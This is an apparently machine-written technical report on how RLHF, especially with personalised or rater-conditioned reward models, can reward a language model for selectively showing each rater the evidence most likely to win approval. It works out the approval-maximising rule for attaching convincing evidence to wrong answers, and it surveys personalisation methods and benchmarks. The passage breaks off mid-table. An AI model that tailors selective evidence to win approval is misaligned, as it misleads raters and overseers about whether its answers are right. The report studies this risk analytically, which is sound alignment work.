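# Personalised and rater-conditioned reward models as channels for tailored persuasion

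## Raters, reward models and the choice of evidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. These people, called raters here, are either paid annotators or the model's own users. Developers use the judgements to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how much raters will approve of an output, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well on that function. The usual reward model averages over all raters, but some newer methods fit a separate reward for each rater or user, so that one model can serve people with different tastes and values. These methods raise a problem that economists study as persuasion. If a model supports its answers with evidence and can identify or guess who will judge them, training may reward it for showing each person whatever evidence will win them over, whether or not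 that evidence is relevant to the question.

Most of the ideas needed to think about this already come up with a single rater.

### Training from human feedback

Developers first collect judgements. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one, or a user presses a thumbs-up button under a single response.

In the second step developers fit the reward model. For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

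$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the reward model. Two responses with equal rewards should split the raters evenly. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that raters will choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the $r$ that makes the raters' choices most likely. The formula does not identify the rater, so the result is a pooled reward in which disagreement between raters is treated as noise.

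The third step trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy: a rule that turns an input into an output, or more exactly into a probability for every possible output. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set it out, the goal is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point. With $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty:

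$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is only a fitted guess, and its guesses tend to get worse on outputs unlike the ones that raters judged. The problem has an exact solution:

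$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The ideal trained policy is the starting policy with each output reweighted by its reward. If two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 1 higher, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ that response becomes $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

Shapira and colleagues use this solution to prove that training makes a feature of the outputs more common exactly when the feature has a positive covariance with the exponential weight in the formula, measured across the starting policy's outputs. Their concern is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, which raters sometimes prefer to correction. But the theorem covers any bounded feature of an output, including whether it comes with a quotation that looks convincing.

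### What a supported answer leaves open

A supported answer comes with evidence, such as quotations, that the rater can inspect. For example, a policy asked whether a drug prevents migraine might answer yes and quote two sentences from a trial report. Supported answers are appealing for training because most raters can check whether two sentences back the answer, even though few know the pharmacology.

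Somebody or something has to pick the two sentences. A trial report runs to many pages, other trials exist, and some passages count against the answer. The selection can mislead even if every quotation is accurate, for example by giving the headline result and leaving out the paragraph on patients who dropped out. The policy can therefore choose which evidence to present even if it never invents anything.

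Raters judge only what they see, and this limits what the reward model can learn. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works through cases in which two different behaviours look identical to the human judge, so the learned reward must be the same for both. Similarly, if a right answer and a wrong answer come with equally convincing quotations, and the rater has nothing else to go on, no amount of rating data will separate them. Training can still shape the policy's evidence rule, meaning how often it shows convincing evidence when its answer is right and how often when its answer is wrong.

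### One rater and one evidence rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard economic model of this choice. In its example, a prosecutor and a judge both believe that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and must then report all the results. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

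Now put the rater in the judge's place and the policy in the prosecutor's. The rater starts with a prior $p$, the probability she gives to the answer being right before she sees any evidence. She wants to approve right answers and reject wrong ones and minds both mistakes equally, so she approves when her posterior (her probability after seeing the evidence) reaches 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she could go either way, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's convention has her approve. The policy earns reward from her approval whether or not the answer is right. Suppose it always shows convincing evidence for right answers, and shows it for wrong answers with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule her posterior on seeing convincing evidence is

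$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

This reaches 1/2 as long as $(1-p)\,q \le p$. The largest $q$ that still persuades her is therefore

$$q = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Take a sceptical rater with $p = 0.2$. The formula gives $q = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. Out of 1,000 answers she expects 200 to be right. All 200 come with convincing evidence, and so do 200 of the 800 wrong ones. Whenever she sees convincing evidence the odds are even, so she approves, and the policy collects 400 approvals where complete honesty would have brought 200. Other values of $q$ do worse for the policy:

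| $q$ | Posterior on convincing evidence | Answers approved | Answers the rater judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 28% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% | 80% |

Approval climbs until $q$ reaches 0.25 and then collapses, because beyond that point the evidence no longer persuades the rater. A rule with more grades of evidence could not raise approval above 40 per cent either. Whatever evidence she sees, the rater approves an answer only if it is at least as likely right as wrong, so at least half of the answers she approves must be right. Since only a share $p$ of all answers are right, she can approve at most a share $2p$, which is 40 per cent here.

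The last column is worrying because, at the policy's best $q$, the rater judges 80 per cent of answers correctly, no more than if she had rejected them all unread. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a more general version, in which an AI system informs a person about several yes-or-no facts and gains whenever she guesses yes. If the facts are independent, the system does best by applying the rule $p/(1-p)$ to each unlikely fact separately, and she learns nothing useful. If the facts are correlated, her score may improve, but to at most one and a half times what she would have scored from her prior alone. In their worked example, she reaches about 1.26 times that score.

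*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that, in general, a system optimised to produce a particular decision does better with a noisy report than with an honest one, provided it can commit to a way of reporting. The paper limits this claim to incentives, whatever the training objective. The formula gives the reporting rule that would earn the most approval, but does not guarantee that a particular training run will find it.

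Some of the model's details are easy to change. A credulous rater, with $p$ of 1/2 or more, would approve without reading anything, and she still approves if the policy attaches convincing evidence to every answer. A stricter rater, who approves only when her posterior is at least $t$, lowers the limit to $q = p(1-t)/\big((1-p)\,t\big)$, which is about 0.06 for $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.8$. The model also applies when the policy has no access to the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the "state of the world" can stand for the best information the sender could obtain, so "right" can mean right according to that information.

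The assumption of a shared prior is harder to justify. Suppose the policy is right 60 per cent of the time but the rater believes it is right only 20 per cent of the time. She uses her own prior, so the limit stays at $q = 0.25$, but the policy now wins approval for $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 70$ per cent of its answers, and six in seven of the approved answers are right. The rater does much better than she would by rejecting everything, because she underestimated the policy. Raters' beliefs about a system do seem to be changeable. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used priming to change what people believed about an agent's capabilities, and their preferences changed with their beliefs. The participants judged an agent's behaviour rather than quotations, so the study supports the general point that priors affect ratings, but the size of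 the effect here is unknown.

### Can a policy commit to its rule?

The prosecutor's advantage depends on timing. In Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019), the sender picks a rule and the receiver observes it before the case arises. Economists call this the commitment assumption. A language model makes no such commitment to its raters, so it may seem a poor fit for the sender's role.

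The policy can be treated as committed because its weights stay fixed while raters judge a given version, and those weights determine how it handles right and wrong answers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, also interpret commitment as fixing the weights of one version of a model and deploying it. Kamenica's example of school grades is a close parallel. The school may know every student's ability before it chooses a grading policy, but if the school is large, the persuasion model still applies as long as employers know how the school grades.

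*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark study, takes the opposite view. It argues that language-model advisors usually speak after seeing the input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify, so it starts from cheap talk, the economists' model of costless messages from a speaker whom no rule binds. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) prefers the persuasion model because RLHF selects text for the beliefs it produces in the reader. Seeing the input first is a weak objection to that model, since the school also sees the student before grading. Cheap talk is also an awkward fit for quotations, which a rater can check against their source. The objection about verification is a good one, though. Commitment requires more than fixed weights, because the receiver must also know the rule for choosing evidence, and nobody reads that rule off a model's weights.

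Even if the objection succeeds, the 40 per cent calculated above remains a ceiling for a rational rater who shares the policy's prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game.

Raters could instead learn the rule from experience. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, remark that in a long interaction sender and receiver learn each other's strategies, and the situation starts to resemble commitment. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) treat this more precisely in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*. Their receiver learns the true state after each round and estimates how often each signal has gone with each state. They bound the sender's loss from her uncertainty about these frequencies, and the bound grows as her posterior nears the point where she would switch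 actions.

Setting $q = 0.25$ puts the posterior exactly on the threshold, so sampling error can easily leave a rater's estimate too low for approval. Suppose a rater has checked 25 answers with convincing evidence and approves the next such answer if more than half of them were right. Under $q = 0.25$, each was right with probability 1/2, so she meets her condition for approval only half the time, and approval falls from 40 per cent to 20. Under $q = 0.15$, the posterior is 0.625, the condition is met about 90 per cent of the time, and approval is about 29 per cent. A policy should therefore do better with raters who learn from small samples by being more honest than the formula requires.

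But the tally only works if the rater discovers the truth afterwards. A user who follows a policy's advice on fixing a boiler will soon find out whether it was right, but a paid annotator who rates an answer about migraine drugs may never find out. Learning also has a side effect that the simple model omits. A rater who counts how often convincing evidence went with right answers learns the policy's real accuracy as well as its evidence rule, and with enough cases her original prior stops mattering. Lasting differences between sceptical and credulous raters are therefore most plausible on questions where raters get little feedback, which are also the questions where the case for commitment is weakest.

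### Raters who take evidence at face value

A naive rater ignores how the policy selects its evidence and treats convincing evidence as proof, as if $q$ were zero. The policy's best rule is then $q = 1$. It attaches convincing evidence to every answer and she approves them all, so at $p = 0.2$ she is right 20 per cent of the time, whereas rejecting every answer would have made her right 80 per cent of the time. The ceiling of $2p$ no longer holds, because it depends on her discounting the evidence correctly. The same happens if she assumes any $q$ up to 0.25, since she will still approve every answer that comes with convincing evidence, however often such evidence actually appears.

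A reward model that stays frozen during the third step of training behaves like a naive rater. It keeps valuing convincing evidence as much as raters did when they gave their judgements, even as the policy starts showing such evidence more freely. Suppose it gives an answer a reward of 1 with convincing evidence and 0 without, and the starting policy shows convincing evidence for 10 per cent of its wrong answers. By the exact solution given earlier, $q$ is then 0.23 when $\lambda = 1$, 0.45 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.94 when $\lambda = 0.2$. With the two weaker penalties, $q$ exceeds the limit of 0.25, and only the drift penalty restrains it during that round of training. The overshoot can be corrected only with fresh ratings, and only if the raters have noticed by then that the evidence has become less reliable.

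In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as sender against a second language model with fixed parameters. The sender's reward depended on how far the receiver's stance moved towards a given claim, regardless of whether the claim was true. Training raised the sender's persuasion gains significantly, to a level comparable with that of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other receiver models. When 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts from a separate, untrained pairing, they found that the receiver had mostly revised its beliefs in a reasonable direction and by reasonable amounts. The experiment is decent evidence that ordinary training can find persuasive strategies against a receiver that does not adapt. It did not test whether a learning rater would hold the policy to something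 like $p/(1-p)$.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a sender that does not commit to a signalling rule but can change it from round to round, much as developers update a policy between batches of ratings. If the receiver's learning method does at least as well in the long run as any fixed way of responding to the signals, the sender can still get close to the payoff it would get with commitment. If she also could not have gained by systematically swapping one action for another, the sender cannot get appreciably more than that payoff. The sender can get much more from some learners that meet only the first condition, at least in some persuasion problems.

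In the approve-or-reject problem, the policy does not seem to gain by building up credibility and then exploiting it. Suppose 20 per cent of its answers are right ($p = 0.2$), and the rater approves answers that come with convincing evidence as long as such evidence has been right at least half the time so far. The policy gives convincing evidence only for right answers among the first 300 ($q = 0$), then for all of the next 100 ($q = 1$). The rater approves 60 of the first 300 and all of the next 100, which is 160 out of 400, or 40 per cent. This is the same ceiling as before, so even a rater who only keeps a running average can hold the policy to it, provided that somebody tells her which answers were right.

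## How a reward model is conditioned on a rater or user

So far, this report has considered a policy trained against one rater at a time. Developers usually collect judgements from many people who disagree, and a reward model trained on the pooled judgements serves some of them badly. Rater-conditioned reward models were first developed to address this problem, and they take the rater's identity, profile or past choices as an extra input.

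### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer detailed answers and choose the more detailed of two responses 90 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent prefer short answers and choose the detailed one only 10 per cent of the time. In the combined data, the detailed response wins 66 per cent of comparisons ($0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$). The Bradley–Terry model reproduces that figure with a reward gap of $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$, which matches neither group, since the gap is 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority.

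Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that, in this situation, the pooled model's predicted preference equals the share of judgements in favour of a response, and that this prediction is always further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's. In the example, the prediction is off by 24 percentage points for the majority and 56 for the minority. Each group's error is the other group's share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' preferences, so the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

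Li and colleagues describe the first result as majority voting. A vote share still partly reflects the minority's preference, but policy training can remove most of that influence. If both responses start out equally likely and the drift penalty is $\lambda = 0.2$, the trained policy gives the detailed response about 96 per cent of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common way to account for differences between raters, which gives each rater $u$ a single number $\beta_u$ for how closely her choices follow the shared reward. The predicted preference for $y$ over $y'$ is then $\sigma\big(\beta_u\,(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)$. A low $\beta_u$ makes a rater's choices noisier, but no positive value can make her prefer a short answer when the shared reward favours a detailed one. Another method, distributional preference learning, estimates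 how widely rewards vary across people but cannot be used to identify which person wants what. Other developers keep a single reward and build it around the least satisfied group. The designs below let the reward vary from person to person.

### An embedding for each known user

Li and colleagues call their method P-RLHF, for personalised RLHF. It learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for every user in the training data. In the version with individual preferences, the embedding has a shared part and a personal offset:

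$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

The language model receives $e_u$ together with the prompt. If the user has also supplied a description of herself, the model receives it as ordinary text. Training adjusts the shared part, the offsets and the language model together until the model favours the responses each user chose. A user who was not in the training data has no offset, so the model uses $e_0$ instead.

P-RLHF does not need a separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution for the trained policy so that the reward can be read off the policy:

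$$r(x,y,u) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + c(x,u)$$

The term $c(x,u)$ does not depend on the response, so it cancels when a user compares two responses to the same prompt. Training can therefore fit the policy directly to people's choices. The policy here also takes the user variable as an input, whereas in the designs below that variable might be given only to the reward model.

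Li and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic tasks and on real conversations with 1,500 users, and reported that it aligned with individual preferences better than ordinary RLHF or prompting. Its main weakness is handling new users, because each offset is tied to one user's identifier and the system can learn it only by training on that user's judgements. Much of the later work replaces this lookup with a procedure that infers the user variable from a few choices.

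### A latent variable inferred from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, usually shortened to VPL. It treats whatever sets a user apart as a latent variable $z$, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly. The reward depends on $z$, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

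$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)$$

A neural network called an encoder reads several comparisons by one user, written $D_u$ here, and returns a probability distribution $Q(z\mid D_u)$ over her latent variable. A second network, the decoder, takes a value of $z$ drawn from that distribution and computes the reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\ln P(y \succ y'\mid x,z)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

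where $y$ is the response the user chose. The first term rewards correct predictions of her choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard normal, so that the encoder does not read too much into a few comparisons, and $\beta$ sets its weight. For a new user, the system needs only a few comparisons and one pass through the encoder.

The method requires several judgements from the same person but no demographic information. A choice reveals only the difference between two rewards, so the fitted rewards can be large for one user and small for another, which makes it harder to train a policy on many users at once. Poddar and colleagues bound the scale of the rewards by adapting a pairwise classification method. On their language datasets, they report that the method predicts preferences 10 to 25 per cent better than earlier methods.

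Those gains have not held up well on harder data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns practically the same distribution for every user and the decoder ignores $z$, leaving a single shared reward. They attribute the collapse to sparse, noisy choices, which make $z$ hard to learn, and to a decoder that can already predict many choices from the text of the responses. A heavy penalty on $z$ is unlikely to be the whole cause, because on one of their datasets the collapse occurred at the smallest $\beta$ they tried and not at larger ones.

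Their repair came from an experiment with imaginary users. They took a real user's comparisons and reversed every choice, which creates a person with exactly opposite preferences. In a healthy encoder the mean $\mu$ of the latent distribution changed sign, while the log variance $v$ stayed about the same. In a collapsed encoder neither changed. Kim and Kim therefore added a loss that pushes every encoder towards the healthy pattern:

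$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(v,v_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

The first part is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. The second part is 0 when the log variances point the same way, and $\eta$ balances the two parts. The full method, swap-guided preference learning, also lets $z$ follow a more complicated distribution and lets the decoder rely less on $z$ when a user's preferences are unclear.

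The main test used four types of simulated user. GPT-4 had scored a set of responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and each user type always chose the response that scored higher on its own criterion. VPL collapsed at every setting and predicted about 57 per cent of choices, the same as a single shared reward. The repaired method reached about 62 per cent. With only two user types (helpfulness and honesty), the gain was about one point. VPL sometimes avoided collapse on the two-type data, but it barely outperformed the shared reward even when most of its latent dimensions were active. An encoder can evidently tell users apart without learning much that helps predict their choices.

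### Shared rewards with personal weights

Reward factorisation learns a small set of basis rewards that all users share, and gives each user her own weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ scores a different aspect of a response. Suppose $\phi_1$ measures thoroughness and $\phi_2$ measures brevity. Response A scores 2 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity, and response B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.6 and B a reward of 0.2, so she should choose A about 80 per cent of the time. With the weights reversed, A's reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.8, so she should choose A about 40 per cent of the time.

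The basis rewards are learned from all users' data, so a new user adds only $K$ unknown weights. LoRe and PReF (both 2025) work this way, and PAL uses a related design with shared preference prototypes. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares all three with its own method and describes how they fit each user's vector from her labelled comparisons, by gradient descent or regularised logistic regression. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same linear form but studies whether a model can infer a new person's weights from a few examples in its input, without a separate fitting step. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses the linear structure for choices among any number of responses, with Bradley–Terry as the two-response case.

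Weights fitted to a few choices can be badly wrong. Users in PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the responses, have only 5.7 conversations each on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines factorisation with an encoder like VPL's. Each comparison gives a rough estimate of the user's position in a shared space of preferences, along with a variance. The method averages these estimates, weighting each by one over its variance so that more certain estimates count more. Each basis reward also occupies a region of this space and gets a larger weight the closer the user is to it.

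They also make the predictions more cautious when a user's weights are spread over basis rewards that disagree. Their loss divides the expected reward gap $\mu_\Delta$ by a factor that grows with the variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$ across the bases:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x,u) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

In the example with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. The variance lowers the predicted chance of choosing A from 80 to 75 per cent.

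Sharing information this way helps most with users the system has not seen before. Lee and colleagues ran one test on PersonalLLM, which simulates users by mixing existing reward models in different proportions. In its most diverse setting, PReF predicted 94.4 per cent of choices for users in its training data but only 81.1 per cent for new users, well below the 90.5 per cent of a single shared reward. Lee and colleagues' own method scored 95.6 per cent for training users and 95.1 per cent for new users.

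### A written profile in the input

The user variable can also be ordinary text. A developer puts text $s_u$, either a description of the user or a list of her past choices, in the reward model's input and computes $r(x, s_u, y)$. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) places two existing approaches in this group, one supplying past preference pairs directly and the other, PLUS, supplying a written summary of the user's preferences. SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method, infers a persona from the user's past comparisons and prompts a language model with that persona to judge new responses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes going further with test-time training, in which the reward model keeps learning from the user's data at the time of use.

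An advantage of a written profile is that the user could read and correct it. But the profile can contain mistakes. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked annotators to check attributes that a language model had extracted from conversations. Annotators objected to many more of the attributes from real conversations than of those from synthetic ones. Over half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that somebody is learning French because she once asked for a translation. Language models also selected too many attributes for a given prompt, choosing 40 to 60 per cent of them when each human annotator considered about 20 per cent relevant.

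Even an accurate profile may not help a reward model that has never learned to use one. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalized RewardBench* that adding users' past questions to the input of standard reward models made their predictions worse. Predictions improved when a separate model first converted the history into a list of what the user would want from an answer to the current question. Adding the profile had mixed effects on the reward models they fine-tuned for personalisation. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, it lowered accuracy for several methods, including a plain Bradley–Terry reward.

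### How well these models predict individuals

The experiments by Kim and Kim and by Lee and colleagues allow a direct comparison of one shared reward model, the original VPL and a 2026 method. The figures are percentages of held-out choices predicted correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

| Source | Users | One shared reward | VPL | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Four simulated types | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
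| Lee and colleagues | Simulated, most diverse setting | 90.4 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Real people (PRISM) | 60.1 | 59.2 | 61.8 |

With simulated users, the newer methods gain about five points over a shared reward. With real people, the gain is under two points, and VPL does slightly worse than no personalisation. This may be partly because simulated users follow a fixed rule while real people are inconsistent, which limits how well any model could do. The averages also include many pairs on which almost everyone agrees, so the gain could still be large on a few contested questions even though it is small overall.

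A model can become more accurate without learning anything about the individual. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) checks for this by predicting each user's held-out choices with three rewards: one fitted to the whole population, one fitted to that user, and one fitted to another user picked at random. The paper counts only the difference in accuracy between the last two as the gain from personalisation.

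Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues' benchmark, tries to isolate personal preference through the way its response pairs are written. It uses real users' questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a checklist of what the user wanted from the answer. For each of the 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the checklist and one designed to avoid it. Five annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. On satisfying the checklist, the responses that followed it averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5. On factual accuracy, the responses that followed the checklist averaged at least 4.9 and the others between 4.5 and 4.8.

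Without a user profile, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash itself, reached 75.94 per cent in its best subject area. This figure measures how far general ideas of a good answer overlap with personal ones. When the model was also given the checklist, it scored between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. To close this gap of more than 20 points, a model would have to learn about the individual. Not all of the 76 per cent reflects good judgement. The annotators found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful overall, and simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and the frequency of function words, picked the right response 61 to 65 per cent of the time.

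The specialised methods did no better. Without profiles, the fine-tuned version of VPL scored between 58 and 67 per cent, SynthesizeMe between 58 and 62, and PAL about 50. These scores are weak evidence of how the methods perform as designed, because the benchmark has only one question per user and no past choices to learn from, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt each method to work without them. Other datasets have the same shortage. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* could compare its method with VPL, PAL, LoRe and the rest on only one family of tasks, because in the others no user had any labelled preferences.

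A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. Ma and colleagues ranked six general-purpose reward models by accuracy on their benchmark, then used each one to train a small language model and ranked the resulting policies. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.37, although that was higher than for two earlier benchmarks. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy.

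Zhang and colleagues come closer to asking whether people want personalised answers at all. Five language models each wrote generic responses and responses personalised to attributes that human annotators had agreed were relevant. Three annotators then compared the two versions and judged 54.6 per cent of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

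That figure is weak evidence about rater-conditioned reward models. The annotators were judging on behalf of other people, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. The reward models were small, learned from ratings of 80 items, and predicted a general human rating instead of an individual's. However, disagreement among the annotators probably does not fully explain the low figure. If the target was the average of the three annotators' ratings, as it was for the language-model judges in the same study, a standard reliability formula suggests that a perfect predictor of what the ratings had in common could have reached a correlation of about 0.77.

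The value of personalisation also seems to vary widely between people. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, responses conditioned on a user's profile won 62.8 per cent of comparisons for users who express themselves freely, 61.3 per cent for critical users and 38.1 per cent for users who respond only lightly. For this last group, the profile made responses worse on average.

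### Belief and taste in a single number

A rater may reject an answer because she dislikes it or because she doubts that it is right. The fitted user variable will reflect both, although all of these methods treat it as a description of what she likes.

To see how, write Bayes' rule in logarithms. Let $L$ be the log likelihood ratio of the evidence, the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. A rater with prior $p_u$ has log prior odds of

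$$\ell_u = \ln\frac{p_u}{1-p_u}$$

and after seeing the evidence her log odds are $L + \ell_u$. The rater in the earlier examples approves when this sum reaches zero, which is the same as a posterior of 1/2. A stricter rater requires a higher total, and someone who enjoys the style of the answer, or hopes that it is true, might accept a lower one. Let $a_u$ stand for all such influences, which change her approval without changing what she believes. She then approves when

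$$L + \ell_u + a_u \ge 0$$

Real judgements are noisy, so a reward model would more plausibly fit a probability of approval:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(L + b_u), \qquad b_u = \ell_u + a_u$$

Only the sum $b_u$ appears in this formula. Consider three raters, the first with a prior of 0.2 and the other two with a prior of 0.4:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior $p_u$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
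| Log prior odds $\ell_u$ | −1.39 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Taste and strictness $a_u$ | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Fitted user variable $b_u$ | −1.39 | −0.41 | −1.39 |
| Likelihood ratio at which she approves | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Approval at a likelihood ratio of 4, with noise | 50% | 73% | 50% |

A and B have identical tastes, but their fitted variables differ by 0.98 because their priors differ. A and C have the same fitted variable. C's prior that the answer is right is twice A's, but this is offset by her higher threshold for approval, a posterior of 8/11, or about 0.73. A and C are therefore equally likely to approve, whatever evidence the policy shows.

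More approval data cannot separate $\ell_u$ from $a_u$. Extra ratings make the estimate of $b_u$ more precise, but adding any amount to $\ell_u$ and subtracting the same amount from $a_u$ leaves every predicted approval unchanged. Varying the strength of the evidence does not help either, because it changes $L$ by the same amount for both raters.

Comparisons between two responses avoid the problem only in part. If both responses give the same answer, the prior cancels, just as $c(x,u)$ did in the DPO formula. But suppose one says that a drug prevents migraine and the other says that it does not. If $\ell_u$ is now the rater's log prior odds that the drug works, and $a_u$ her liking for a yes over a no, the chance that she chooses the yes is

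$$\sigma\big(\ell_u + a_u + L_{\text{yes}} - L_{\text{no}}\big)$$

where each $L$ measures how strongly a response's evidence supports its own answer. Belief and taste again enter only as a sum.

A user variable will encode a prior only if the prior affects that person's judgements in a consistent way. General distrust of the system's answers would affect nearly all of the person's judgements. Distrust of drug companies would affect only those on certain prompts, but a reward model that takes both the prompt and the user variable as input can learn that pattern too. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared part $e_0$ of their embedding captures common preferences, on matters such as factuality. But A and B may both want only true answers and still disagree about which answers are true, and the personal offset would then record their disagreement as if it were a preference.

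*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a different pair of quantities. It models each reward as a normal distribution and shows that comparisons alone cannot determine its mean and spread, because different combinations predict exactly the same choices. The ambiguity disappears if each response also has two labels recording whether its value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The corresponding solution here would be to ask raters, before they see the evidence, how likely they think an answer is to be right. This would give $\ell_u$ directly, and subtracting it from $b_u$ would leave $a_u$.

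Existing tests do not show how much the fitted variables reflect users' beliefs rather than their values. Kim and Kim's simulated users all use GPT-4's judgments of which responses are true, so they differ only in what they value. Personalized RewardBench keeps both responses largely accurate and varies what the user wanted. The people in PRISM may well hold different beliefs, but predicting their choices requires only $b_u$, regardless of what it represents.

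The same is true of winning their approval. Under the evidence rule used earlier, convincing evidence has a likelihood ratio of $1/q$, so, ignoring noise, the largest $q$ that still persuades a rater becomes $e^{b_u}$. This limit is 0.25 for both A and C, and 0.67 for B. A developer cannot tell from the fitted variable whether A is doubtful or merely strict, but the policy can determine how much evidence will persuade her without making that distinction.

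## What the policy can know about its rater

A fitted user variable is an input to the reward model, and the policy may never receive it. Even if the reward model recorded exactly how much evidence each rater needs, a policy with no information about who is judging would still have to apply the same rule to everybody for how much evidence to give. How far training can push a policy towards tailored persuasion therefore depends on what information the policy can get about its rater.

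### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | What the policy receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on the rater, but the policy is blind | The prompt only | A developer fits a reward for each annotator, then trains one model for everybody, scoring each output with the reward of an annotator drawn at random |
| The policy is told the type | The prompt and a user variable or written profile | Li and colleagues' P-RLHF, where the language model receives the user's embedding along with the prompt |
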